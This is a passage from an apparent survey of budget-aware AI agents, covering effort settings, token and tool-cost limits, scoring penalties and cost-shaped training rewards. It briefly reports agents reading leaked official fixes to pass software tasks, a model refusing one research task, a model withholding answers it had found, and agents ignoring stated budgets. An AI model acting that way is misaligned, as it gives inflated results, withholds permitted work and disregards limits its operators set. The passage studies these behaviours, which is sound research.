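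*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort couldn't improve the success rate. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made nearly twice as many calls. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. With reasoning off, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

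Some of the apparent gain from effort was also spurious, because the project histories in the software tasks contained the official repairs. Sol read the official repair in 16% of tasks at low effort and in 75% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at very high effort fell from 77% to 59%. They also found that starting at the lowest effort and switching to the highest only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. Like running A before B, this works only where a reliable check exists.

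### TasteVal and the cost of experiments

An agent that does AI research also uses hours on expensive chips, and a badly chosen experiment wastes them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores how well a model uses those hours. It has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and can last at most 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

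Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs by measuring how much chip time each used to reach the weaker run's final result. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model matched the expert's result after 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's efficiency often differed greatly between tasks. Opus refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its score. On average, a run cost $282 for Opus and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

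The 40 hours don't include the model's own thinking, so a model can reason at length to avoid running an experiment. That is sensible when experiments are the scarce resource, but it may not save money. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, which could be due to chance, and the total bill rose by 53%. TasteVal also doesn't test whether an agent stops at the right time. The agent's instructions are to get the highest possible score, and it keeps going until one of the two budgets runs out.

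### Charging for wrong actions

The harm from a failed attempt can far exceed the price of the tokens it used. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that gives up and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

Exams have long had a milder form of this problem. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that if a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, saying "I don't know" is never the best choice. They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". A model whose chance of being right is *p* then gains from answering only if

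*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9.

A ranking that doesn't penalise guessing can favour the agent that guesses. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, o3 scores 38.8% and GPT-5 scores 35.2%. But Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* reports that GPT-5 guessed less and that a larger share of the answers it gave were right.

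The same rule can score decisions to act or abstain. A needed action earns one point, a needless one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and doing nothing scores zero. The table applies this to DoGBench, where GPT-5.5 made 79 needed documentation updates and 25 needless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 made 65 needed updates and 5 needless ones.

| Threshold | Penalty for a needless update | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
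|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 54 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | –146 | 20 |

GPT-5.5 scores higher only when the penalty for needless updates is small or zero. The instructions didn't state these penalties, though, and either agent might have behaved differently if they had. Doing nothing may also do harm, since a missed update leaves readers with wrong documentation. Deducting points for missed updates lowers the confidence an agent needs before it should act, while deducting points for every action raises it. If each action loses *c* points, whether or not it was right, the agent should act only when *p* exceeds *t* + *c*(1 − *t*). With a threshold of 0.75 and a deduction of 0.2, *p* must exceed 0.8.

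To follow such a rule, a model must estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B was somewhat too cautious when given explicit confidence thresholds, because it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the proper weight. Kapoor and colleagues found that AssistantBench's instruction not to guess, which set no threshold, also led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even after it had found the right information.

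### Why capability tests need generous budgets

People who test whether a model could be dangerous have good reason to object to tight token budgets, because they need to know what it could do for somebody willing to pay for more, and an agent that runs out of tokens may look incapable. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by giving six models far more tokens than usual (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

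| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

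The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, but the gains differ so much between benchmarks that no single token budget suits them all. A tight limit lowers results most on long tasks because they need the most tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, leading models succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human about two hours, and that with 50 million tokens they succeed as often at tasks that take about fourteen hours.

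A buyer and a risk tester can both get what they need from a curve of success against spending. McFadyen and colleagues let each agent run up to a large limit and recorded the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at a budget *b* is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point:

*S*(*b*) = (number of runs with first success at or before *b*) / (number of runs).

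A buyer can use a curve of success against spending to find the point where further gains are no longer worth their cost. A risk tester looks at the highest spending level tested. If success is still rising there, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

These curves can overstate an agent's performance because they count the first correct answer even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues found lower success on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. The curves may also understate performance at small budgets, because an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked faster.

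Sometimes staying within a budget is part of the task. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools within a stated budget. When the researchers stopped cutting off runs that exceeded it, Claude Opus 5's average score on one task rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The higher score is the better guide to what the model can build, while the lower score better reflects what a customer with a fixed budget would get.

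### Choosing and stating a limit

Testing is expensive, so every curve has to end at some limit. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited agents to three hours per task for cost reasons. In that test, 42% of successes came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have moved the model Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. AISI is working on a more principled way to choose the limit, by checking whether a larger budget still lets agents complete harder tasks.

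What a spending limit measures depends on whether it is set in time, tokens or dollars. Hy4 typically solved a task in 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but each step took it 141 seconds, compared with 23 for the fastest model. A time limit therefore penalises slow computing as well as wasted actions. A token limit doesn't account for differences in price, and a dollar limit buys a different amount of computing whenever prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for buyers, who care about the bill, and more stable measures for researchers comparing models over time.

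Evaluators also have to decide which costs to count. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent spent about $25 building a simple phone app and submitting it to Apple's App Store, then about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had approved it. Evaluators who stopped counting at submission would have missed nearly all of that spending.

A spending limit needs a rule for scoring agents that reach it. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests for chip design, grades whatever the agent has produced by then. It checks spending between calls, so one long call can exceed the limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, gives no credit to an attempt that costs more than $0.80. An agent that finishes the job for $0.81 could pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore state the rule,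 along with the limit's amount and unit, the costs it includes and whether the agent knew about it.

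## Telling the agent its prices and budget as it works

The easiest way to make an agent more careful is to include in the text it reads what each action costs, how much it has spent and how much it has left. This requires no training, and anyone who can edit the agent's instructions can do it. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested overspent even when given a price and a budget, but other experiments have had better results.

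### Stating prices and spending

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools priced at random between 5 and 50 units a call. Some agents had no information about costs, while others could see the prices and, after each call, their spending so far. Agents were able to go over budget, but the task then counted as a failure.

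| Model and information | Average spending per task | Tasks kept within budget | Tasks solved within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no costs shown | 102 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, costs shown | 43 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano, no costs shown | 146 | 25% | 18% |
| GPT-5 nano, costs shown | 38 | 88% | 49% |

Both models chose somewhat cheaper tools when they were shown the costs, but most of the saving came from making fewer calls. Dividing average spending by the average price per call suggests that GPT-4.1 mini's calls fell by half and GPT-5 nano's by nearly two thirds. So a good deal of the overspending came from missing cost information rather than a fixed habit. But GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on a third of the tasks.

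### Budget Tracker

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a more detailed notice called Budget Tracker and tested it mainly on agents that search the web and open pages.

1. The instructions give the agent one allowance for search queries and another for pages. They also give advice for each stage. With at least 70% left, the agent should try three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. As the allowance shrinks it should ask fewer, narrower questions, and below 10% it should make another call only if it has to.
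2. The agent reasons about its next step and justifies its choice of tool by what remains.
3. The software runs the call, then adds to the text how many queries and pages the agent has used and how many are left.
4. The loop ends when the agent answers or uses up either allowance.

The software enforces the same limits on agents without the tracker, but those agents can't see the limits coming.

To compare costs, the study adds up tokens and tool calls in money:

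cost = token cost + Σᵢ *nᵢPᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of calls to tool *i* and *Pᵢ* is the price of one call. Tokens cost whatever the model's provider charges, with a discount for cached text, and each query or page costs a tenth of a cent. The measure covers only what the account holder pays, not the load on the sites the agent visits.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

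| Limit for each tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches per question | Pages per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues report that the tracker cut costs by 31% at similar accuracy, but that figure compares the last two rows, which have different limits. At the same limit of ten, the tracker *raised* the cost by 31% and accuracy by 2.5 points, so it helped the agent make better use of a small allowance but didn't make it spend less.

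With a limit of 100, accuracy was 1 to 2.6 points higher with the tracker in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of search questions, though some of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The effect was much bigger for coding. On the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 55.4% with the tracker and 36.8% without it, using about 46 calls either way. With the average so close to the limit, many agents without the tracker were probably cut off in the middle of a fix, whereas an agent that sees the limit approaching can submit what it has. Consistent with this explanation, the gap shrank to seven points when the limit rose to 70.

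The tracker provides both a count and advice on how to search, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects, so some of the gain may come from the advice.

### Why a larger allowance alone did little

Without the tracker, raising the limit from 30 to 100 added only half a search per question. Accuracy rose by two points, probably because about 9% of the questions had been reaching the limit of 30. No question reached the limit of 100, and raising it further did not help. The agent was stopping because it believed it had an answer or because it was stuck. A limit that the agent can't see affects it only by cutting it off, so raising the limit doesn't change runs that already end before reaching it.

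Agents with the tracker kept improving as the allowance grew, because they could see that they had calls left and used them. BATS, the same study's fuller system, also plans the search, checks each proposed answer against the question, and uses any remaining budget for new attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice as many as the plain agent, but it made 87 searches per question and cost $1.10 per question, compared with 10 cents for the plain agent. Each additional correct answer therefore cost a little over $8.

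That may be a good price for an investigator but far too much for someone settling a bet, and the agent can't tell which of them it is working for. The tracker's text includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, but not the cost of a search or the value of a right answer. Having budget left doesn't justify another search if that search will be worth less than it costs.

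### Can an agent forecast its own spending?

Knowing its remaining budget is more useful to an agent that can estimate how much it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models could make this estimate, using box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software faults and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. They recorded each rollout, then showed the same model the rollout up to each step, with a summary of what it had used so far. At every step, the model had to give a lower and an upper bound on how much more it would use, or declare the task impossible within the budget.

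For a successful rollout with true remaining cost *R*, a range from *L* to *U* scores zero if it misses *R*, and otherwise

max(0, 1 − (*U* − *L*)/*R*).

If the agent turns out to need another 1,000 tokens, a predicted range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,600 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

The best agents at a task were often not the best at predicting its cost. On search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 76%, but its predicted cost ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness. This figure is rough because they link it to different measures of awareness in different places, and they have success rates for only 15 combinations of model and task.

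The errors were much more consistent in direction. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models tended to be the most optimistic. The models were also slow to recognise failure. In rollouts that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the warnings came in the last fifth.

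Even late warnings can save money. Stopping each rollout at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failures, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and the 40 that fail cost a dollar each. If stopping early saves half of that, or $20, but also ends three attempts that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $6.70. The savings also come from replayed rollouts, and an agent in use would need tokens to make the forecasts.

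After training to imitate examples, a small Qwen model judged whether a puzzle was feasible with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. But even after further reinforcement learning, its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. In the warehouse, where the number of steps was fixed, projecting the average spending so far often predicted total spending about as well as the frontier models did. When a job's length is known, the software can do that calculation and show the agent the result.

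### Planning when prices change

An agent that forecasts its total cost well may still miss the cheapest way to do the job. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with travel-planning tasks that have several steps in a fixed order. Each step has its own tool, priced at random between 15 and 25 units. Bundles carry out several consecutive steps in one call, for slightly more or less than the separate tools would cost. If two steps cost 18 and 22 separately and a bundle does both for 39, the agent should take the bundle.

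On tasks with five steps, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84% and GPT-4o only 14%, though GPT-4o completed 90% of the tasks. On tasks with eight steps, GPT-5 fell below 75%. If every run of consecutive steps except the whole task is available as a bundle, there are 15 ways to divide up five steps and 127 ways to divide up eight. Models that wrote out more of the possible routes before choosing did better.

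These scores overstate how wasteful the models were. GPT-4o overspent by an average of about 1.2 units on five-step tasks, less than a tenth of the price of one step, and much of that came from redundant calls. The routes differed so little in price that missing the cheapest one usually cost almost nothing. When the researchers widened the price differences, the models found the cheapest route more often.

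Unannounced price changes partway through a task caused more trouble. GPT-5's rate of exact matches dropped by around 20 percentage points, and in the hardest version it fell to 35%. Agents were told when a tool was banned, and bans did less damage even though they moved the cheapest route further from the original one. The models seem to have had trouble noticing the new prices as well as replanning around them. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing, but it would be easy to add a line to the agent's text whenever a price changes.

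### INTENT and simulated tool calls

An agent can also look ahead before it pays for a tool call. Liu and colleagues built a planner called INTENT for the same 765 tasks with randomly priced tools. It checks each call as follows.

1. The agent proposes a call and its reason for making it.
2. A separate model, trained on records of past calls, invents a plausible result in which the call gives the agent what it wanted. The agent continues from there, with invented results at every step, until it reaches an answer. This reveals the calls that it is planning to make.
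3. Another model estimates the probability *ρ* that each of those calls would really give the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs 1/*ρ* attempts on average, so a call priced at *c* has an expected cost of *c*/*ρ*.
4. INTENT adds up these costs and multiplies the total by a caution factor, *γ*. If the result fits within the remaining budget and the agent can afford the proposed call, the call goes ahead. Otherwise INTENT blocks it and shows the agent the simulated plan, so that it can choose another.

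Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans two calls, one at 12 units with a 0.8 chance of success and one at 20 units with a 0.5 chance. Their prices add up to 32, but their expected cost, including retries, is 12/0.8 + 20/0.5 = 55. INTENT blocks the plan if *γ* is 1 and allows it if *γ* is 0.8, which lowers the total to 44. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because an agent usually learns from a failed call and does better on the next attempt.

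With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 64% of the tasks within budget and GPT-5 nano solved 76%, compared with 31% and 49% when they could only see the costs. Part of the gain comes from enforcing the budget, since a simpler search that abandoned any path going over budget reached 45% and 57% without simulation.

INTENT also used about three times as many tokens as agents that only saw the costs. The extra tokens are worth it if each call buys an expensive satellite image. But in the Budget Tracker tests, tokens made up more than four fifths of the plain agent's bill, so tripling them to avoid a few cheap searches would cost more than it saved.

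### Supplying the probabilities

To decide whether an action is worth taking, an agent needs to know the likely gain as well as the cost, and a price list gives only the cost. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the agent estimates of the probabilities needed to estimate the gain. Their simplest test is a game with three boxes, one containing a prize worth 1. The agent can guess immediately or check a box first, but each check multiplies the prize by a stated factor *γ*. It should guess as soon as one box's probability is greater than *γ*, and otherwise check the most likely box. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it should guess immediately if *γ* is 0.5. If *γ* is 0.9, it should check first, which raises its expected winnings from 0.6 to 0.86.

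Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. The low score without the probabilities is unsurprising, because a player who lacks them has no basis for choosing a box. But even with the probabilities, the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games when its reasoning was turned off.

In a more realistic test, the model answered factual questions and could search once, but searching multiplied the value of a right answer by a stated factor, such as 0.6. Searching every time raised accuracy from 23% to 58%. With a factor of 0.6, the model should search only if it is less than about 35% sure of its own answer (0.58 × 0.6). But Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was wrong by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used results from other questions to cut this error to 3 points, then put the corrected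 confidence in the prompt.

The model then searched more when searching was cheaper. Its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, a difference that may be due to chance with 1,000 questions. The gain was also about 0.01 on a task that involved reading data files. Better probabilities affected when the agent chose to act, but so far they have improved its results little outside the game.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects tools before the agent starts work, instead of leaving the choice to the agent. A separate model ranks the available tools by how likely the task is to need them. A small classifier then goes down the ranking and picks a stopping point, and the agent gets only the tools above it. Each list of tools has a payoff of 1 if it includes everything the task needs and 0 if it doesn't, minus a charge for every tool on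 it. If the charge is 0.12 per tool, adding one more tool is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a complete list by more than 12 percentage points. Because two tools are sometimes useful only together, the classifier is trained by comparing stopping now with the best longer list.

On 67 customer-service tasks, agents given an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 58% for agents given all seven, though that difference could be chance. Success fell to 24% when the researchers left out a single tool that the task needed. The method also limits only which tools an agent has, not how often it uses them.

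### What developers offer

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives Claude a token allowance for a whole job, covering its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer. The model receives a running countdown and uses it to set priorities and finish cleanly, for instance by summarising its findings. In mid-2026 the feature was in beta on four models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

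The allowance is advisory. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers, says in its documentation that it does not enforce a hard cap, so a user who needs a guarantee must also set an enforced limit. Anthropic recommends first running a sample of typical tasks without a budget to find out how many tokens they normally use.

The countdown may also fall more slowly than the bill rises. Under Anthropic's instructions for tracking it, the tokens the model writes and the tool results it receives apparently count only once. But the provider bills for the whole conversation again at every step. In the earlier example of a job that adds 2,000 tokens a step, the countdown would drop by about 40,000 tokens over twenty steps, while the model would read 480,000. A user who cares about dollars would need to work out the bill separately.

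An earlier control limits only the tokens used for internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, users of Claude 4 models can set this maximum, and the model may use fewer. With effort settings, such as those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the user instead picks a level from low to very high. The level changes how many tokens the model typically uses but doesn't give the model or the user a specific limit.

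### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the agent sees | Training needed | Cost of running it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated costs | Tool prices and spending so far | None | 24% to 44% fewer tokens than with no costs shown | Kept within budget on 67% and 88% of tasks, up from 35% and 25% |
| Budget Tracker | Calls used and left, with advice for each stage | None | At a limit of 10 searches, 6.8¢ a question instead of 5.2¢ | 12.8% correct instead of 10.3%; much larger gains in coding |
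| Stopping on a forecast of failure (*BAGEN*) | Its own usage so far | None | A forecast at every step | 28% to 64% of tokens saved on failures; success down 1.6 to 4.2 points |
| INTENT | Prices, remaining budget and, after a blocked call, the simulated plan | Separate models that simulate the tools | About three times the tokens of stated costs | 64% and 76% solved, never over budget |
| *Calibrate-Then-Act* | Prices and estimated probabilities | A small correction or predictor | An estimate before each task | Reward up by about 0.01 on realistic tasks |
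| Shorter tool list (*Scores Are Not Decisions*) | Fewer tools, no prices | A small classifier | A ranking of the tools before each task | 4.4 tools instead of 7, no detectable change in success |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Stating costs is the obvious method to try first, since it reduced both tool spending and token use. Simulation makes sense only when a mistaken call costs far more than the tokens needed to avoid it.

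### Why information helps some agents and not others

Information helps most when not having it was affecting the agent's choices. The tracker made a large difference to coding agents that kept running into a limit they couldn't see, but only a small difference to search agents that rarely reached their limit of 100. Which number to show the agent also depends on the decision it is making. An agent that knows the price of a token may still need a running total, just as the Connecticut households saved more with a display.

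The agent must also be able to use the prices and budget it is given. Qwen3-8B had all the information it needed in the box game but still played badly without reasoning. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, kept to its budget more often than GPT-4.1 mini did with the same information, although the two models differ in other ways. An agent can also reason correctly from a bad estimate. If it believes it is nearly finished, as the models in *BAGEN* usually did, one more call looks worthwhile at almost any price.

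Some agents barely change their behavior even when they have the relevant numbers. In Wang and Xu's game, Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always claimed at first sight when it had to submit code, whatever the stated price. A longer notice is unlikely to change that. Such an agent needs a different reward in training or a limit it can't exceed.

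## Putting the cost of acting into the training reward

An agent has no reason to learn to keep to a budget if overspending during training does not lower its reward. A cost-shaped reward lowers the score when a rollout spends more or goes over its budget. The many ways to design such a reward produce noticeably different agents.

### Eleven rewards in one experiment

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven rewards while keeping the models, tasks and training method the same. The researchers trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the AppWorld tasks, the agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. In the BabyAI tasks, it moves around a grid, sees only the squares near it, and has to reach or carry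 objects.

A rollout in AppWorld works as follows.

1. The instructions give the task and a total budget, along with advice on saving that resource. For a budget of steps, the advice is to put several calls to the apps into one block of code.
2. The agent writes a block of code, and the software runs it and counts the cost. In a step budget, each block costs one, however many calls it makes. In a call budget, each call to an app costs one, including calls that look up documentation. In a token budget, everything the agent writes counts, including its reasoning, but the text it reads is free.
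3. The software adds the remaining budget to the result. An agent that has overspent sees by how much, and with most of the rewards it can carry on.
4. The rollout ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches a much looser limit, which is 40 steps for the 9B model.

Lamb and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each environment and each type of budget. They trained each copy with six budgets, picking one at random for each task. The 9B model's step budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

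One of the eleven rewards, the baseline, depended only on success. The agent trained with it still read the same budget and advice at every turn.

### What each reward pays

Let *R* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let *c* be the rollout's resource use divided by its budget, so *c* = 1.4 means 40% over budget. The table shows the values that the baseline and six of the cost-shaped rewards assign to four rollouts with a budget of 10 steps.

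| Reward | Rule | Success at 8 steps | Success at 14 | Failure at 6 | Failure at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only baseline | *R* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trunc | *R*, but the software stops the rollout at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | *R* within budget, 0 over it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* within budget, −1 over it | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − min(1, *c*/2) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
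| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* within budget, *R* + 1 − 2*σ*(2(*c* − 1)) over it | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Dual | *R* within budget, *R* − *Λ* − ½ min(1, *c* − 1) over it | 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0 | −0.70 to −0.20 |

(*σ* is the logistic function. *Λ* is a price between 0 and 0.5 that changes during training.)

The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which compares each rollout's reward with its group's average. Suppose these four rollouts form a group. Under Gate the average is 0.25, so the failure at 6 steps falls below it and training makes the choices in that rollout less likely. Under Gate-Neg the average is −0.25, so the same failure is above it and training reinforces those choices. Gate-Neg therefore trains the agent to give up early rather than overspend, even if overspending would have solved the task.

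Sigmoid-Gate and Dual always score a late success at least as high as a failure within budget. Linear-Cost also subtracts reward for steps within the budget, so finishing in four steps earns a reward of 0.80 and finishing in eight earns 0.60.

Some of these rewards come from the training of much larger models. Lamb and colleagues credit Gate-Neg to the developers of Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost to the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. So task-only reward is not universal, though much research still uses it.

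### Which rewards worked

The untrained models did badly even though they could see their budgets. Within the largest budget tested, 36 steps, the 9B model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks and the 4B model solved 19%. Training with the task-only reward raised within-budget success, but the agent still often exceeded its budget. Agents trained with the better cost-shaped rewards solved more tasks within budget and stayed within budget more often.

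To compare the cost-shaped rewards with each other, Lamb and colleagues calculated each one's regret. If a model trained with the best reward for some budget solves 60% of tasks within that budget, and the same model trained with Gate solves 57%, Gate's regret there is 3 points. The table shows each reward's average regret over all the budgets in eight settings, which pair each of the two models with three types of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI.

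| Reward | Average regret (points) | Share of budgets at which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% |

The differences among the top four rewards are probably too small to rank them, because most of the results come from a single training run with one random seed. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the step-budget training with two more seeds, within-budget success varied by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by about ten points at medium budgets for Linear-Mag. The experiment can still separate good rewards from bad ones, since Linear-Mag, which had the worst average regret (14.01), generally stayed behind Sigmoid-Gate with every seed.

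Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally had the highest budget compliance, as its payoffs would suggest, but they gave up some successes in exchange. Gate-Neg suits an operator who can't cut the agent off and can't tolerate an overrun. If the software will stop the agent at the limit, compliance matters less and Gate or Dual is the better choice. No reward produced perfect compliance, so a strict budget still needs a hard limit.

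Gate and Trunc give the same reward in all four examples, but Gate's regret was less than half of Trunc's. Under Gate, an agent that runs over budget finishes its rollout, scores zero and learns from the comparison with rollouts that succeeded within budget. Under Trunc, the software stops the rollout at the limit, so the agent never practises the choices that come after it or learns to avoid them. Trunc does make training cheaper, because the steps after the limit aren't run.

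### Where the savings came from

Agents with a step budget saved steps partly by bundling calls into a single step. At a budget of 10 steps, the agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step, and at 32 steps they made about 1.5 or 1.6. The baseline agent made about one call per step at every budget, although it received the same advice to bundle. In one BabyAI rollout with a budget of seven turns, the agent planned its route, sent seven moves in one block and finished in four turns.

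Task-only training may have weakened the model's initial tendency to save steps by making more than one call in each. At a budget of 15 steps, the untrained 9B model made 1.45 calls per step and the baseline agent made 1.03. These averages cover only rollouts that ended within budget, so they may not describe each agent's usual behaviour. But the change makes sense, because the main instructions tell the agent to write small pieces of code and check that each one works. An agent has little reason not to do this when extra steps don't lower its reward.

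Bundling two calls into one block saves a step but puts the same load on the app, so an agent that learns to keep within a step budget may not reduce the load on the services it uses. When the budget limited the calls themselves, the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was and changed comparatively little with the stated allowance. Perhaps the agent needed most of its calls or couldn't tell which ones to drop. Either way, a developer who wants to reduce a particular cost should penalize that cost directly rather than a convenient substitute.

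In AppWorld, the trained agents also did well at budgets they had not trained on, both between the six training values and, for steps and calls, outside that range. The agents trained on step budgets were also tested on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some of which used unfamiliar apps, and on 3,116 tasks from ASTRA, a test of personal assistants that work with email, calendars and contacts. The better cost-shaped rewards generally still outperformed the baseline on both sets. ASTRA is a fairly easy test of transfer, though, because Lamb and colleagues adapted it to use the same Python interface as AppWorld and nearly the same instructions.

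### What the baseline says about habits

The baseline agent spent more on hard tasks than on easy ones, but about the same amount whatever its budget. It could therefore adjust its effort, but it didn't adjust to the stated budget. This is some of the best evidence so far that an agent rewarded only for success will disregard a limit it can read.

The task-only reward does not explain the whole problem, because the untrained models were also poor at keeping to their budgets and the reward only failed to correct this. But it may also have taught the baseline agent that budgets were irrelevant, since the agent saw one in every practice task and was never penalized for exceeding it. Ordinary task-only training does not have this effect. An agent that had never seen a budget in training might respond better, as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano did when Liu and colleagues showed them the price of each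 tool.

Overspending also doesn't prove that the extra steps were wasteful. When nothing cut the agents off, those that spent more generally solved more tasks. The instructions never gave the value of a success, as in Wu and colleagues' test of search prices, so the experiment measured how well agents obeyed a limit rather than how much they wasted.

The 9B model lost the habit, if it was one, after only 120 training updates with a better reward. But both models belong to one family and are far smaller than the leading agents, and all the tasks were simulations. Every trained agent also received advice with its budget, and Lamb and colleagues did not test the advice, the running total and the reward separately.

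### A price that adjusts itself

A fixed penalty for overspending has to be the right size. If it is too small, the agent ignores it, and if it is too large, the agent becomes timid. Constrained optimisation avoids the guess by setting a target for how often the agent may overspend and letting training find the price that achieves it. Lamb and colleagues write the problem as maximising the success rate subject to

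Pr(spending > *b*) ≤ *δ* for every budget *b*,

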